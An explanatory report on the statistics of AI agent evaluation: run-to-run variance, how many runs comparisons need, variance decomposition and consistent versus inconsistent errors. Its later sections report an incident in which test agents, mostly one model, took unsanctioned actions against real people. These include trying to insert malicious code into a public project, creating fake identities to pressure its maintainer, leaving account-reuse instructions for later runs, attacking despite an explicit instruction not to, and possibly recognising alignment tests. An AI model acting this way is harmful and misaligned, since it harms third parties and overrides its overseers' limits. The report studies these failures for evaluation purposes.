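We can't use these figures to estimate a return rate, however, because the study included only failed runs. A run that made an early mistake, corrected it and succeeded would not have been in the sample. A language model also wrote the annotations, and no human checked a subset of them, though in 59% of cases the model marked where a run went wrong within one step of an earlier human label.

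For each failed run, the same language model judged which safeguards could have caught the error:

| Safeguard | Share of failed runs it could have reached |
|---|---|
| An independent judge that reads the unused evidence | 74% |
| A fixed statement of the task and its limits | 67% |
| Checking beliefs against the real environment before acting | 43% |
| A rule for stopping runs that make no progress | 40% |
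| Recording the source of every stored fact | 38% |

Restoring the agents to their state just before the error would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the stopping rule, so the agents would probably have made the same mistake again. After an unlucky token, by contrast, another attempt from the same point might well succeed.

Wang and colleagues did not rerun the agents with any of these safeguards, so the table shows where a check could help but not how often it would. Blocking a bad action also may not remove what led the agent to propose it. In Yi and Song's experiment, after the harness blocked a risky action, the agent proposed another of the same kind within three steps in 42 of 60 cases.

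Song and Cai tested several changes to how agents work and found that the best choice depended on the task. In the simulated shop, agents did best with stronger checking or no change. In the household tasks, they benefited more from exploring further or using memory more.

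## What can still be predicted when a single run cannot?

We may be unable to predict what one run of a model will do and still know how often its runs succeed. Similarly, forecasters can't tell whether it will rain in Paris on a particular day next July, but they can estimate fairly well how many wet days the month will have. This works if there are many comparable runs, the distribution of results stays the same, and we care about an average or a frequency. These conditions may hold for a company whose agent handles 10,000 refunds a month, but not for a customer who is waiting for just one.

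### Why totals are steadier than single tasks

The agent DeepSWE-preview solved an average of 34.4% of 500 programming problems over ten runs with the R2E-Gym scaffold. If an agent has a 34.4% chance of solving a problem, its score on that problem is either 0 or 100%, with a standard deviation of 47.5 points. If it has the same chance on each of 500 independent problems, Jordan's formula for independent errors gives its total score a standard deviation of 2.1 points. The standard deviation can't be higher for independent problems with this average, because a problem that the agent always or never solves adds no variation.

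Bjarnason and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 1.5 points across ten runs. We can also predict it roughly from the shares of problems that the agent solved at least once and every time in five attempts. Fitting a smooth distribution of success chances to these shares gives about 1.3 or 1.4 points. Ten runs are too few to estimate a standard deviation precisely (the 95% interval is about 1.0 to 2.7), but independent noise on each problem is enough to explain the variation, even though the runs diverged almost from the first token.

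Independence matters a great deal here. If the results on every pair of problems in a test of N problems had a correlation ρ, the standard deviation would grow by a factor of

√[1 + (N − 1)ρ]

With 500 problems, a correlation of 0.01 between results on different problems would raise the spread in the score from 2.1 points to 5.2. A server fault that affects a whole run could cause such a correlation, as could a training seed that changes a model's default answer, as in Kirouane and Petrocheilos's logic questions.

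### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose the true average scores of two agents differ by Δ, and each agent's score has a standard deviation of σ between runs. The number of runs needed for each agent is about

n = 2 [(1.96 + 0.84) σ / Δ]²

The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Bjarnason and colleagues calculated n for the smallest, median and largest standard deviations they had measured:

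| True difference | σ = 0.7 points | σ = 1.5 points | σ = 1.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 runs | 36 runs | 51 runs |
| 2 points | 2 runs | 9 runs | 13 runs |
| 5 points | 1 run | 2 runs | 3 runs |

Halving the difference to be detected quadruples the number of runs needed. At the median, detecting a one-point gain on 500 problems takes 36,000 attempts across the two agents. The formula assumes that σ is known and that the scores follow a bell curve. The second assumption looks reasonable because 11 of the 12 settings passed a standard test for it, but the test is weak with only ten runs per setting.

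More runs improve the estimate of an agent's success rate only on the problems tested. DeepSWE-preview's score has a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, which accounts for about half of the total variance. The rest comes from some problems being harder than others, so even with unlimited runs, the estimate of its success rate on similar problems would have a standard error of about 1.5 points. Wang illustrates this with two models whose answers never change between runs. One gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and the other gets 52. Repeating the test will always reproduce the gap, but another 100 questions could easily reverse it.

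Pairing two models' scores question by question makes a difference between them easier to detect. A hard question tends to lower both scores, so much of its effect cancels in the difference. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming exercises, Wang estimates that two typical models must differ by 11 points for a significant result if each is run once and the scores are not paired. The estimate falls to 8 points with either pairing or averaging over repeated runs, and to between 2 and 4 points with both.

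Comparing two training recipes requires training each one repeatedly, which takes far more compute. Kirouane and Petrocheilos measured a standard deviation of 4.4 points between seeds. They calculated that, for a 90% chance of detection, they would need about 11 training runs per recipe to confirm their largest effect, 6.3 points, and about 40 to confirm one of 3.2 points. Both were beyond their budget.

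### Splitting the variance into parts

A score can vary because of the training seed S, the prompt wording P and the random draws during generation. The law of total variance, applied twice, separates the three:

Var(Y) = Var_S(E[Y|S]) + E_S[Var_P(E[Y|S,P])] + E[Var(Y|S,P)]

Y is the score, and E is an average. The first term is how much the average score varies between seeds. The second is how much the wording changes the score of one trained model, and the third is the sampling noise that remains when the model and the wording stay the same.

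Suppose two equally likely seeds and two wordings give these average scores, and repeated runs in any one cell have a standard deviation of 1 point:

| | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed A | 78% | 74% | 76% |
| Seed B | 70% | 66% | 68% |

The two seeds are each 4 points from the overall average of 72%, so the seed variance is 16. Each wording is 2 points from its model's average, so the wording variance is 4. Sampling adds 1, for a total of 21. The seed accounts for 76% of that, the wording for 19% and sampling for 5%.

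The second term also includes any interaction between seed and wording. If seed B had scored 66% with the first wording and 70% with the second, the three shares would not change, but neither wording would be better on average.

Someone who runs only model A with the first wording will measure a variance of 1, however many times they run it. The seed shifts all of that model's runs by the same amount, so the shift doesn't appear as variation between them. Resampling one model therefore gives no information about what another seed would have produced.

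For a study with s seeds, k new wordings for each seed and m runs of each wording, the variance of the average score is

V_seed/s + V_wording/(sk) + V_sampling/(skm)

If the variances from training seed, prompt wording and sampling are 16, 4 and 1, testing one model with ten wordings and 100 runs of each gives an average score with a variance of 16 + 0.4 + 0.001, or about 16.4. Testing four models once each, with a different wording for each model, gives 4 + 1 + 0.25, or 5.25. Four test runs therefore give a more precise estimate of the training recipe's average score than a thousand runs of a single model, but they require training three more models.

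Seed variance matters to a developer who plans to reuse the training recipe, but not to a customer who has already chosen a finished model. If some seeds produce models with a skill and others produce models without it, the average may not describe any actual model.

### Studies that measure several sources together

Several recent papers measure more than one source of variation, and their results differ too much for the seed variance of one training recipe to be used as an estimate for another. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) tested finished mathematics models with three sampling seeds, averaging 32 answers to each problem. The standard deviation was 0.2 to 0.8 points on a set of 83 competition problems and 0.7 to 1.2 on a harder set of 30. Three training runs of the paper's own method varied by about 0.3 points, so the training seed made little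 difference there, but it made a large difference in Kirouane and Petrocheilos's experiment, which used greedy decoding and so involved no sampling.

*Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) compared the effects of prompt, model choice and sampling. Between 10% and 34% of the variance arose within a single model. A study that collects only one output per prompt cannot separate this variance from the effects of the prompt or the model.

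*Brittlebench* (2026) divides the variance between the test questions and changes to the prompt. It assumes that runs at temperature zero are practically identical, so any variation between them counts as variance from the prompt. The paper therefore treats its estimate of the prompt's share as an upper bound, which seems right because ordinary servers still produce varying text at temperature zero.

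Averaging over more runs doesn't remove the effects of some choices. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) separates random differences between questions, wordings and repeats from the effects of the temperature, the model and the scoring method. More questions, wordings and repeats reduce the random part. But if a rigid scoring program rejects correct answers because of their wording, more runs will repeat the error. The paper recommends reporting how much the result changes when such choices change.

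### What a clean test record rules out

If a behaviour occurs with probability p in each independent run, the chance of not seeing it in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest p that is still compatible with a clean record, at the usual 95% level, makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because −ln 0.05 is almost 3. After 100 clean runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, and after 1,000 it could be 0.3%, which is 3,000 cases in a service that handles a million requests. For ten clean runs the exact limit is 26%, so Gupta and colleagues note that their ten runs per question give little precision for rare events.

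A short test could easily miss a serious behaviour, as a case from July 2026 shows. AISI was testing whether models could break into simulated computer networks. The models had open internet access, and their developers' filters against cyber misuse were switched off. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, describes 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious incident, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it.

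Ten in 122 is 8.2%. At that rate, ten test runs would show nothing 43% of the time (0.918¹⁰), and it would take about 35 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour once. But the 122 runs were a mixture. They covered seven models and two simulated networks, and nearly all the unsanctioned actions came from one model, Anthropic's Mythos 5. AISI attributes two actions in a single run to GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest to Mythos 5, which implies the following rates:

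| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate | Chance that ten runs show none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 75% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | Unknown |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% | 43% |

The 43% figure therefore applies to ten runs drawn at random from this mixture of models. It is much too high for Mythos 5 and much too low for GPT-5.6 Sol. The other five models had 44 clean runs, which give an upper limit of about 7%, but that limit holds only if all five behave alike.

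The conditions also varied between runs of the same model. AISI had misconfigured some of the prompts, so the agent wrongly believed it could solve the task only by going beyond its limits. This probably made unsanctioned actions more likely, although some agents took them even with correct instructions. The runs were not independent either. One agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Ten affected runs therefore give less information than ten independent runs would, and error bars that assume independence are too narrow.

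### Consistent and inconsistent errors

An average failure rate doesn't reveal whether a model keeps making the same mistake or makes a different one each time. In Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, the errors of a fixed model split into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average behaviour is from the target, and variance is how much its individual attempts scatter around that average. The paper's main measure, error-incoherence, is the share of the error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model always picks the same wrong answer, and 1 if its attempts scatter but their average is right.

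Hägele and colleagues link bias and variance to different kinds of risk. A powerful system that consistently pursued the wrong goal would have a large bias, whereas failures from variance would look more like industrial accidents. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open Qwen3 models on software problems and questions about science, general knowledge and safety, usually with at least 30 samples each.

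On questions where the models reasoned longer, a larger share of their error was inconsistent. This could be because those questions are harder, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. When they split the attempts at the median length, the longer half was clearly more inconsistent but about as accurate as the shorter half. The same happened on software problems when they split the attempts by number of actions.

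This is better evidence than the comparison between questions, but it doesn't prove that reasoning longer causes inconsistency. A run may get longer because it has already gone wrong. When Hägele and colleagues gave the models a larger reasoning budget, the inconsistent share fell slightly for all except Sonnet 4.

As the Qwen3 models grew to 32 billion weights, their errors on easy questions became more consistent. On the hardest questions, the share of error due to inconsistency stayed the same or rose, though the trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small transformers to imitate a program that searches for the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. As these transformers grew, bias fell much faster than variance, which suggests that they learned the right target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably over many steps.

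The inconsistent share of error can rise even when variance falls. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 0.30 and a variance of 0.10, and a large one has 0.05 for each. The inconsistent share rises from 25% to 50%, although both kinds of error are smaller in the large model.

Averaging several answers reduces only the variance. With o4-mini, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged and the bias did not change, as theory predicts. If the squared bias is 0.1 and the variance 0.3, averaging ten answers lowers the variance's share of the error from 75% to 23%. An agent that acts in the world often can't average its attempts, for example when it sends an email.

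The researchers conclude that advanced systems on complex tasks will probably fail in inconsistent ways rather than by pursuing a stable wrong goal. But they believe their tasks had well-specified targets, and they expect bias to dominate where training rewards the wrong thing. They did not test what causes the inconsistency. They sampled from fixed models and never varied the training seed, so an error that one model makes every time might be absent from another trained by the same recipe. The commercial models they tested are also well behind the strongest ones of 2026.

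Another problem arises when the outcome is yes or no. If a model does something harmful in a share q of runs, and should never do it, the squared error is q, the squared bias is q² and the variance is q(1 − q), so the inconsistent share is 1 − q. Unsanctioned actions occurred in 21% of Mythos 5 runs, which gives an inconsistent share of 79%. The result would be the same whether the agents blundered at random or followed the same deliberate strategy each time, so rare but purposeful harm counts as almost entirely inconsistent.

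A follow-up to the AISI incident suggests that this matters in practice. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) restarted the worst run in a simulation, just before the agent submitted the malicious code. They edited the agent's summary of its earlier work to include up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample, even though, when asked separately, it usually said correctly that the attack would harm a real person. After they added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

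When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, every clearly invalid argument they found in its reasoning also supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Most of the original Mythos 5 runs never took an unsanctioned action, but once one run had reached this point, its behaviour was highly predictable. Comparing only final outcomes can't distinguish such one-sided errors from scattered mistakes.

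### Where averages mislead

A measured rate may no longer apply when conditions change. Järviniemi and colleagues also gave eight models 100 simulated cybersecurity tasks, each starting with a summary of earlier failed attempts. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party in 60% of these runs, whereas only 21% of its original runs had involved any unsanctioned action. GPT-6 Astra did so in 32% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 never did.

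The two rates of zero are hard to generalise to real use. When GPT-5.5 did not attack, it mostly cited a practical obstacle, so it might attack more often where attacking is easier. Opus 5.5 mainly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task, but the newer Anthropic models also suspected much more often than Mythos 5 that they were in an alignment test. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell whether the newer models are better behaved or better at recognising tests. Astra's rate has the opposite problem, because Astra stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, and it might behave differently if it believed they were real. More runs of the same simulation would not settle either question.

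Averages can also hide failures that happen together. Suppose 100 copies of a model each process one document a day, with an error rate of 5%. If the errors are independent, there will be about five a day and almost never more than 15. But suppose the errors all come from a shared flaw that is triggered by a certain kind of document. If every document is of that kind on one day in 20, and none is on the other days, there will be 100 errors on that day and none on the others. The average is five a day in both cases. A majority vote among the copies would remove nearly all the independent errors but none of the shared ones. Using different models may not be enough either, since every model whose answers Järviniemi and colleagues analysed gave some of the same invalid arguments about the maintainer.

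Some decisions depend on a single run. If an agent gets 2% of payments wrong and makes 1,000 small ones, its owner can expect about 20 errors, give or take four or five, and set money aside for them. If it makes one payment large enough to ruin the company, the error rate can help the owner decide whether to let it try, but later successes can't make up for a failure. The attempt to insert malicious code in July 2026 failed because a human maintainer refused to approve it. According to AISI, the margin in several of the cases was narrow and depended on human vigilance.
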